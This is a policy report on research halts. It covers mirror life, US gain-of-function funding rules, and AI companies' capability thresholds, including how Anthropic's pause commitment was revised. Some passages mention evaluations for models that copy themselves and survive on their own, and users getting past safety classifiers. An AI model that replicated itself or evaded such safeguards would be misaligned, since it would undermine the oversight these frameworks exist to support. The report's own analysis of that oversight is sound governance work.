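The pause made it easier for US officials to change the rules, and they introduced a policy on dual-use research in March 2012 and a special review for H5N1 funding in February 2013. It seems to have changed the researchers' own plans much less. In August 2013 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 20 colleagues announced plans for similar experiments on H7N9, another bird flu virus. The US government imposed the next halt in 2014, when it stopped funding such work.

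### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. On its own, it should work as well as an ordinary bacterium, but immune systems would have trouble recognizing it, viruses infecting it and predators digesting it.

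Researchers warned about mirror life in *Science* as early as 1992, but governments later funded work towards it. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million as recently as 2019 to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related projects.

Zimmer (2024), in the *New York Times*, describes how some of these researchers changed their minds. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, took his concerns to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks. The foundation brought together immunologists, plant biologists, evolutionary biologists and people working on mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. They spent weeks searching the literature for a reason the danger was not real. "We've all done our best to shoot it down," said Vaughn Cooper,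 an evolutionary biologist. "And we failed." Adamala still found the idea of a second tree of life "incredibly cool", but she and her colleagues abandoned the work.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report behind it. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, argue that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and might spread through many ecosystems with little to stop them. They recommend that:

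- nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards;
- funders state that they will not support attempts to create them;
- governments and scientists prevent the production of a full mirror genome, or of a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell;
- regulators consider monitoring purchases of some of the chemical building blocks.

They want no new restrictions on mirror molecules made for medicine, which can last longer in the body because natural enzymes cannot easily break them down. They also want most research on synthetic cells to continue.

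The Asilomar scientists thought the right containment would let most experiments go ahead, but Adamala and colleagues think no containment would be enough for mirror bacteria, because labs have accidents and bacteria evolve. Even if a mirror bacterium were perfectly contained, others would learn from it how to make one, and removing its safeguards would be comparatively easy. Adamala and colleagues would therefore stop the work well before anyone creates one.

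The halt ends only if "compelling evidence" emerges that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Like the objections to geoengineering, the halt could sustain itself by blocking the research that might end it. This risk is smaller for mirror life, because researchers can test some of the main claims with harmless mirror molecules. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that it should not be hard to check whether the immune system would detect mirror bacteria. His group's simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The evidence on immunity is less certain, partly because the sugars that help immune systems tell self from non-self vary in handedness between species. Nobody has said how much evidence would count as compelling, or who would decide.

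The warning has affected funders most. Renaissance Philanthropy announced in November 2025 that it would not fund research towards mirror organisms, and Ireland reports that several American funders have taken similar positions. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, took the smaller step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes using an existing compact among funders to restrict money for the riskiest projects.

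Scientific bodies have been more hesitant. Participants at a 2025 conference named after Asilomar signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows it would pose no severe risk. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But as of February 2026, to Fady's disappointment, no major scientific body had imposed one, even on work aimed directly at creating mirror life. The National Academies' 2026 report on synthetic cells uses a mirror microbe as a hypothetical example of why governance may need to start early.

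The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that some researchers saw little sense in calling for moratoriums before anyone had established that mirror life was feasible or dangerous. One scientist consulted for Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) did not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody had come close to making mirror life. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, told Cara that we do not know whether such organisms would be stable outside tightly controlled conditions. At a debate in Geneva in June 2026, participants also asked who was setting the agenda. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that public agencies paid for the early science, whereas much of the campaign against it has links to philanthropies concerned with existential risk. The question about influence is fair, but the answer does not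 affect whether an immune system would recognize a mirror bacterium.

The hardest disagreement is over where to stop. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror ribosome would make mirror proteins far more easily than chemists can. It would also bring a mirror cell much closer. Fady would prefer that nobody build a mirror ribosome, but could accept it if nobody then put it into a cell. Supporters say it would make mirror molecules for medicine cheaper to manufacture. Researchers could continue this kind of work in good faith until they were a short step from a mirror cell, and the halt would then depend on everybody declining to take that step.

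Mirror life fails the first question of the four-question test. Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, put its creation 10 to 30 years away, so Adamala and her colleagues gave up a research program, not a finished capability. Their decision has held for two years so far. They gave up work they cared about, but little money that anyone can identify. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* describes interest in the organisms as academic and identifies no beneficial use for them, although the National Academies describe a hypothetical one that captures carbon dioxide. Nobody else has created mirror life, and Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be trying.

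That could change as the parts become cheaper. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy cannot prevent mirror life, because the materials and skills are available worldwide, and that the United States should work with China as well as its allies. In 2022, researchers at Westlake University in China made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genes into RNA, so an agreement without Chinese scientists would leave out some of the people closest to being able to build mirror life.

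### How far the biologists' conditions apply to frontier AI

The three cases differ from frontier AI, and from one another, in ways that affect how easily a halt can hold.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Bird flu, 2012 | Mirror life, 2026 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capable actors** | A small number of labs | Two teams, with other flu labs able to follow | None yet | Several companies, in more than one country |
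| **Funding** | Mostly public; NIH dominant in the US | Mostly public; NIH supported both teams | Public agencies and philanthropies, some now refusing | Investors and paying customers |
| **Distance from a product** | No application yet | Nothing to sell | Decades, if ever | Already on sale |
| **Agreement on the danger** | Wide agreement to wait, less on the risk | Sharp disagreement | Wide on organisms, weak on components | Sharp disagreement |

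A molecular biologist who waited seven months after Berg's letter lost little, but an AI company that waits as long may lose customers while still paying for computing power. This difference probably matters more than the number of capable actors, since there may well be fewer frontier AI companies than there were labs that could have ignored the letter.

Funding matters more. NIH could enforce the rules because it funded competing labs and had no stake in which of them came first. AI companies have no common funder like this. Their investors gain if their own company wins, so an investor who demands a halt at one company mostly helps its competitors. A government could take on NIH's role by attaching conditions to licenses or contracts, but the halt would not be voluntary.

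Researchers may be able to agree to a halt without fully agreeing on the danger. Berg's committee said openly that it did not know whether the experiments were hazardous, but it got scientists to agree to wait a short time for a specific meeting. That is easier to accept than a claim that one's work could cause a catastrophe. AI companies that disagree about the risk of extinction might still agree to put off one kind of training run until a fixed date. Agreeing on what should happen on that date would be harder, as it was for the flu researchers when their 60 days ran out.

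The comparison also depends on the AI capability in question. A halt to all frontier training would conflict with nearly everything in the table's last column. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 are more like recombinant DNA in 1974. Two labs are known to have the capability, nothing is on sale yet, and both labs agree that publishing the methods would be dangerous.

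## Government review of dangerous biology experiments

The flu researchers who stopped their own experiments in 2012 also decided when to start again. The US government has since taken over part of that decision, mainly by controlling research funding, because it has few other means. No overarching federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may hold, use or transfer certain dangerous microbes and toxins. Unlike most other federal rules, it applies even to privately funded labs.

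Up to four parties can object to an experiment before it starts. The scientist first decides whether it needs special review. A committee at the scientist's university checks that judgment, as does the funding agency, often NIH. The riskiest proposals then go to a panel above the agency. Since 2012 the government has repeatedly changed which experiments need this last review and what its possible outcomes are.

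### Lists of agents, then a pause

The United States Government (2012) issued its first dual-use policy during the bird flu dispute to preserve the benefits of biology research while minimizing misuse. An experiment needed special review if it used one of 15 listed agents, such as the Ebola virus, and researchers could expect one of seven results, such as a microbe that spread more easily or resisted treatment. A companion policy in 2014 required universities to set up review committees. Neither policy prohibited any experiments, but when reviewers found a project worrying, they required a risk mitigation plan, which might change the experiment's design, tighten the lab's security or test whether existing medicines still worked on the altered microbe.

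In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally sent live anthrax bacteria to another lab, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes both lapses in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). Neither lapse involved gain-of-function research, but that October the White House paused funding for gain-of-function experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more harmful.

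When the pause ended, Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, said that it had halted 21 projects and that NIH had later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. The MERS virus does not readily infect ordinary mice, so some scientists had been adapting it to mice to test treatments. A rule against making viruses more harmful also covered this work.

Researchers on two of the halted projects kept their awards but had to spend the money on other work, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. ASPR is the preparedness branch of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which also includes NIH. Keeping the grants probably made the pause easier to accept.

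The remaining eleven projects stayed stopped until the government lifted the pause in December 2017. The government had said the pause would last until it adopted a new policy, and HHS had one by then. The pause lasted about three times as long as the flu researchers' own halt.

U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes an informal group of NIH scientists that advised on which projects the pause covered. NIH concluded that certain coronavirus experiments in Wuhan, China, fell outside the pause. Some of the hybrid viruses made there later proved more infectious and more harmful in mice carrying human genes. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group critical of this research, and officials have maintained that the work did not meet the definition. Even so, NIH was deciding whether a restriction applied to work it was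 funding.

### Four projects before the panel

The 2017 framework created a review panel at HHS, above NIH. A funding agency had to refer a proposal to the panel if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen was a microbe that scientists had made more transmissible or more harmful, and that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. ASPR's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework* explains that the definition excluded microbes found in nature, however dangerous. The panel weighed the risks against the benefits and considered whether a safer method could answer the same question. It then advised the agency, which decided whether to fund the proposal.

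NIH referred four projects for review in more than seven years. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that researchers changed or removed parts of three projects to make them acceptable for funding, and that the fourth received no money. The panel recommended changes to two of the four but concluded that no feasible, less risky method could answer those two projects' research questions. Two of the four were the projects whose money NIH had redirected during the pause.

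Over roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 projects and proposals a year involving the agents on the dual-use lists. Most work with a dangerous microbe does not make it more dangerous, so the panel would not be expected to see hundreds of projects. Still, HHS could not be sure it was seeing every project that needed review. GAO found in 2023 that HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so agencies could apply the phrase differently.

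The panel may also have prevented more than the four cases suggest. When NIH's infectious disease institute decided that a proposal needed review by the panel, the researchers could avoid the review by removing the risky part or submitting a different proposal. Nobody outside the government can count the experiments dropped this way. GAO recommended that HHS publish more about its risk reviews, including their outcomes, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

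In May 2024 the White House merged the dual-use rules and the pandemic framework into one policy. It brought more studies under special review but was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus when Zimmer and Mueller (2024) asked. He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn so little about the risky work.

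The 2024 policy took effect on 6 May 2025, the day after President Trump ordered officials to replace it. In the same executive order, he told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place, and NIH did so in June. The suspension covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Officials had 120 days to write the replacement but took more than fourteen months.

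### The July 2026 policy

In the policy it approved on 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research in two parts. First, the work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the protection that a vaccine gives;
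3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other interventions, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the work must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a serious loss of agricultural trade.

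These seven outcomes closely follow the seven in the 2012 policy, but the government has dropped the list of agents. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move to judging research by its potential consequences. The test now covers any microbe or biological toxin that can harm people, other living things or the environment. No federal agency may now fund an experiment that fails the test, whereas the 2012 policy allowed worrying experiments to go ahead with safeguards. Researchers cannot, for instance, get federal money for a mirror bacterium by promising a more secure lab.

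"Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research is work that might lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious harm. Experts would have to expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", so technical possibility alone is not enough. Agencies can fund this research after a review. The policy separately bans federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern and for work abroad by institutions or people of concern.

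Suppose a virologist wants to know how close the H5N1 strain found in American dairy cattle is to spreading between people. She proposes to alter the virus and see whether ferrets catch it from one another. Her proposal would go through these steps:

1. She compares the experiment with the definition and attests to her conclusion in writing. If she thinks it may qualify, she and her university's review committee analyze the risks and benefits before she applies.
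2. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate, and the university attests that she has classified the work correctly.
3. NIH checks the attestations and looks for risky work that the university missed. If it is considering funding the project, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan. The plan has to change the experiment so that it no longer fits the banned definition.
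4. A single review board serving every federal agency examines the plan, if practicable within 90 days, and makes a recommendation. NIH decides.

The virologist's original plan would probably fail the review because she is trying to find out what makes the virus more transmissible. She might save part of it by replacing the live virus with individual viral proteins, which cannot cause an infection.

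If NIH funds the revised project, the university committee must review it at least once a year. If the work unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research, she must stop immediately and tell the university and NIH within 24 hours. If she fails to recognize and report the change, or deliberately makes a false attestation, she could lose the grant and be ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The government may treat her violation as the university's too. New grants and contracts must also make compliance "material" to payment. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which allows the government to sue for up to three times its losses when someone knowingly makes a false claim for money.

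The policy largely exempts work done only on a computer. A scientist may use federal money to develop a model that designs new viruses, or to design such a virus, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the virus. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor the overlap between biology and AI. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, the administration chose to monitor this research but not to ban funding for it.

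Much of this system was unfinished in late 2026. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, so the deadline is either mid-November or mid-January. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still listed the policy under future changes.

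### The objections and the defense

Lipsitch supports tighter regulation but told reporters that the new policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The policy's wording allows either outcome. Its opening passage rules out some research "in any circumstance", but under a footnote to the definition, reviewers are to weigh a project's medical benefits against its possible harms. An official who values the benefits highly could approve a great deal, while a cautious one could stop routine work, such as the common practice of changing which species a microbe infects just to study it in mice.

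In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ASPR defends the new policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The policy does set a single standard, but how clear it is will depend on the guidance. A broad definition has the advantage of covering microbes that nobody has discovered yet, which a list cannot include. GAO also found that adding even a known microbe to a list can be difficult. Listing the Covid virus as a select agent, for example, would have burdened the clinics and labs that were testing and treating patients.

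Another worry is that dangerous proposals will never reach the board. The scientist who makes the first judgment wants the grant, and so does the university. Answering "possibly" instead of "no" means months of extra work and perhaps a refusal. The board may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year, so a wrong "no" has at least a three in four chance of escaping the audit, although NIH may catch it first. The five-year penalty is meant to deter wrong answers, but it also gives scientists a reason to avoid the whole subject, and a stronger penalty would increase both effects. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is intended to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

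Critics of NIH want to take the decision away from it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* argues for an independent commission with final authority over risky grants, and a bipartisan Senate bill has the same aim. The 2026 board partly addresses these critics' concerns. It serves all the agencies and must name its members and report publicly each year. But the funding agencies set it up, its members include government officials, and it can only make recommendations.

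The policy's largest gap is privately funded research. A university that receives federal money must report privately funded gain-of-function work to its main federal funder every year, but the government only encourages the university to stop that work. A company that takes no federal money does not have to report anything under the policy. The government acknowledges in a footnote that ending all such research would need new legislation, and it has asked a group of agencies to look into the options.

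The most serious objection is that the restrictions could harm useful research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM, the main American society for microbiologists, said that shutting down such broad categories of work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. The 40 projects suspended in 2025 partly support this objection. Many were on tuberculosis, which is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. These projects probably came under suspicion because scientists who study drug resistance may have to work with or create resistant bacteria. The suspension also stopped some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

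In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) defends the ban as a way to prevent research that could endanger American lives. At his confirmation hearing, he promised stronger oversight. Officials add that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products, and that the board can review a project within 30 days in an emergency or when national security requires it.

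The evidence is mixed on what benefits a ban would sacrifice. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed thought high-risk gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. The literature GAO reviewed is divided on whether it helps predict outbreaks. The risk is mostly hypothetical. None of GAO's sources identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from this research, although one of the experts was convinced that Covid had.

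Defenders therefore have a fairly strong case that the world could do without a few of the riskiest experiments, but a weaker one for stopping tuberculosis and antibody research along with them. A narrow ban, applied by people who know the field, might do little harm. The 2025 suspension was broad, and it has already lasted well over a year.

### Which parts of the system stopped experiments

Broad funding halts stopped the most work. The 2014 pause halted 21 projects and the 2025 suspension halted 40, while only one project went unfunded after review by the 2017 panel. Both halts worked quickly because officials did not have to justify stopping each experiment first. ASPR has a similar rule against funding gain-of-function research through its own grants. But a broad halt also stops harmless or valuable projects, as the MERS exemptions showed, so officials need a way to exempt them.

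Outside review was more precise, but few projects received it. The 2017 panel changed or stopped all four projects that reached it, although three ended up in a form that HHS would fund. The panel did reasonably well at making research safer but prevented little of it. Like the 2017 panel, the 2026 board cannot overrule the agency paying for the work, so nobody has yet tested a federal board with that power.

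The dual-use lists seem to have produced more paperwork than refusals. FDA officials told GAO that they had never turned down a pathogen project because of its risks. University committees can block a project, since NIH will not fund one that they reject, but no public data show how often they have. Some of the paperwork may still have been useful, because a scientist who has to write down the risks may choose a safer experiment, and a signed attestation gives the government something to enforce. The lists also depended on insiders to raise concerns, and those insiders usually wanted the work to proceed.

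This record suggests that a privately funded AI company would be hard to control in the same way, because the method that worked best depends on government funding.

| Lever | Over a federally funded biologist | Over a privately funded AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding money | Usually stops the experiment | The government can cancel its own contracts, but investors and other customers still pay |
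| Rules that apply whoever pays | The select agent program, for listed agents | No federal license needed to train or keep a model |
| Outside review | A board advises and the funder decides | No federal board with the power to refuse a training run |
| Signed attestations | Required, with penalties for false ones | Enforceable in a federal contract, if the government asks for them |
| Duty to stop and report | Immediately, with notice within 24 hours | Nothing equivalent in the biology policy |

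A government contract could include some of these terms. If an AI company had to attest that it had not trained a certain ability into its models, a knowingly false statement could expose it to the same kind of lawsuit a university could face. But the company could avoid the condition by giving up the contract, while few university biologists could afford to give up their NIH grants.

The biology policy barely applies to AI companies. A company that uses its own money to train a model to design viruses is exempt for two independent reasons: it has no federal grant, and it makes no biological agent. A federally funded lab that wanted to build one of the designs would have to go through the full review, but a private lab would not, unless the design involved a select agent.

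One way to close that gap is to regulate the supply of DNA, which anyone needs to turn a computer design into a virus and which most labs order from specialist companies. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter asking Congress to make those companies screen and record their orders, Nextgov reports. Such a law would apply no matter who funded the research, but it would not stop AI companies from building the model.

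## Writing the limit in advance: capability thresholds at AI companies

No federal board can refuse an AI company permission to train a model, so the companies have written most of their limits themselves. These are usually if-then commitments: if a model can do X, the lab will either put safeguard Y in place before continuing or stop. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the policy's third version. Meta published its own framework in February 2025.

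### What a limit has to specify

The directors of Northgate, the invented lab that held back its author-identifying model, now worry that a later model will help amateurs make a dangerous virus. They write a rule: "If a model could seriously help an amateur make a dangerous virus, we will not release it until it is safe." A determined sales department could get around every part of this rule, though it sounds firm.

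The trigger, "seriously help", needs a baseline. If Northgate compares each model with the best one already on sale, every new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last without ever crossing the line. A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from 2021 tools. For weapons that nobody has made before, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Anthropic also explains some of its vaguer words in footnotes. For example, a "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programs.

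Northgate also needs a test. Since it cannot let amateurs try to make a virus with the model, it has to measure something easier, such as answers to virology questions. A low score may show that the model is harmless, but a high score is much less conclusive, because answering questions is easier than working in a lab. OpenAI accepts that its quick tests can help rule out a capability but cannot establish that a model has it. It also treats any single test result as a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more out of a model.

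Many results will therefore be inconclusive, and the rule needs a default for them. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as past the threshold because it could not rule that out. This default is practical when passing the threshold only means adding safeguards, though even those can take substantial resources. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20% in computing overhead, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). If passing the threshold meant stopping all training, the same default could shut the company down over a harmless model. A stricter requirement gives everyone involved more reason to interpret an unclear result as a pass.

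A promise to wait "until it is safe" is vague. A lab can list the safeguards it will need, which makes the promise easy to check but may commit it to the wrong safeguards, or it can promise to make a convincing argument that the risk is low. Anthropic now prefers arguments because it found lists too rigid for future models, but it admits that companies may disagree widely about what makes a good argument.

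Finally, a lab can change its rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The company must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. A lab that expects to break its rule can therefore relax it first.

Under its longer second draft, Northgate will not release a model if biology graduates using it complete significantly more of the assigned laboratory tasks than graduates using 2023 tools, or if Northgate cannot rule this out. The ban lasts until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying and failing to get past the safeguards. Northgate will announce any loosening of the rule six months in advance. The directors could still break this promise, but someone would now notice.

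### When development itself has to stop

Even Northgate's second draft only sets a condition for release, as most real thresholds do. Anthropic's policy, for example, lets the company keep selling a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, as long as the company maintains certain protections.

OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is one of the few thresholds that restrict development as well as release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

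- It can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and can do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when its user supplies just "a high level desired goal".

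These conditions are more concrete than "seriously help", but someone still has to judge what counts as "many" or "hardened". OpenAI decided in September 2026 that its Astra model qualified, based on evidence that included new attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. That duty ended as soon as OpenAI was satisfied with its own safeguards. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. That September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues for requiring written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. Ideally, the documentation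 would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now.

All four companies have left themselves some room in case their rivals are less careful.

| Company and text | When development must stop | What happens if rivals do not follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | At "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones |
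| Anthropic, July 2026 | In two scenarios that depend on competitors | Its promises to delay mostly lapse |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Never automatically, but its response to a dangerous model may include a halt | It may not adopt its own protocols |
| Meta, February 2025 | At "critical", if it cannot reduce the risk | A model may no longer count as critical |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must confirm what the rival has done, announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Meta's text has no separate clause about competitors, but its definition of a critical model has the same effect. A model is critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta's model no longer qualifies once a competitor sells an equivalent.

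These clauses reflect the replaceability argument and have the same weaknesses. The company invoking one judges how dangerous the competitor's model is and how good the competitor's safeguards are, usually without inside information. If every company has such a clause, one careless release could lower the standard everywhere. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far the standard would fall.

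### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic used to have the firmest commitment of the four. Its 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on those used in biology labs. When a model became dangerous enough to need the next level of safeguards, Anthropic would put them in place or pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models concerned.

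In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several lapses. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, the tests were not designed to provide the promised safety margin, which was meant to catch a dangerous capability before a sixfold increase in training scale could produce it. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

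Version 2.0, which Anthropic published at the same time, was more flexible. Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It dropped the fixed safety margin, having found that nobody could predict it reliably, and stopped naming its tests in advance. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now triggered further testing instead of stricter safeguards. A footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, and it required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. An unclear result counted against releasing the model without the next level of safeguards.

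Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that a theft by one of a few employees would hardly affect this danger.

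Later that month Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, which is the best evidence that the policy worked. To meet the standard, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. These are separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic believes the policy led it to build stronger safeguards, because staff across a fast-growing company had to treat them as a requirement for launch. It also reports that some other companies have added similar classifiers, and that the principles behind these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

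Anthropic is judging its own policy here, and it might have built some of the safeguards anyway. Still, a written deadline plausibly helped, because people who wanted the safeguards could point out that a launch depended on them. Anthropic met its condition and released the model, at what it calls a reasonable cost, so the episode involved no refusal.

### The zone of ambiguity

Thresholds work best if everyone can tell when a model has crossed one. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where they had clearly come close to a threshold but nobody could establish whether they had passed it.

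Anthropic's main example is biology. Its models now pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe. But passing these tests does not show that a model would help a novice in a real laboratory. Finding out requires a trial that gives people laboratory tasks and compares those who have the model with those who do not. Anthropic supported a large trial of this kind, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

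Suppose a trial lasts nine months and the lab releases a better model every three. The results will describe a model three generations old. If that model gave dangerous help, the current one almost certainly does too, and the lab can act on the finding. But if the old model was harmless, the current one may still be dangerous. A slow trial can therefore show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it can hardly ever show that the newest one is safe. Whether the lab pauses will usually depend on whether it requires proof of safety to continue or proof of danger to stop.

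Anthropic added the safeguards despite the uncertainty. That protected its own models, but a company that is unsure whether its model is dangerous has trouble persuading others to act.

The same problem arose with AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for automating the work of junior researchers. It added that ruling out this capability was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that set the threshold.

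### The withdrawal of the pause commitment

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment and separated Anthropic's own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- The zone of ambiguity had weakened the public case that the models were dangerous.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were not adding rules of their own as the company had hoped.
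- A single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting AI models from the most capable state attackers, which found this level of security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

Only the last of these reasons concerns whether Anthropic could keep its own promise. The others explain why the promise had failed to bring other people along. Even the last reason is less decisive than it looks, because the old policy was written for this situation and required Anthropic to pause if it could not build the necessary safeguards. The real change was that Anthropic had come to accept the replaceability argument against pausing alone.

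Critics including Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and Zvi Mowshowitz argue that Anthropic broke a promise. Anthropic's own description of the policy as a public commitment supports them. Outsiders could reasonably have relied on that commitment when deciding to work there or judging how urgently the industry needed regulation. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one before its models reached the higher levels, partly because it expected keeping it to be too hard.

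Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a living document. It could have kept the promise on paper by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy, but it says it rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It preferred to admit the problem and promise only what it could deliver. The company followed its own procedure for changing the rules, and it had already warned in the 2024 footnote that its safeguards might depend on competitors.

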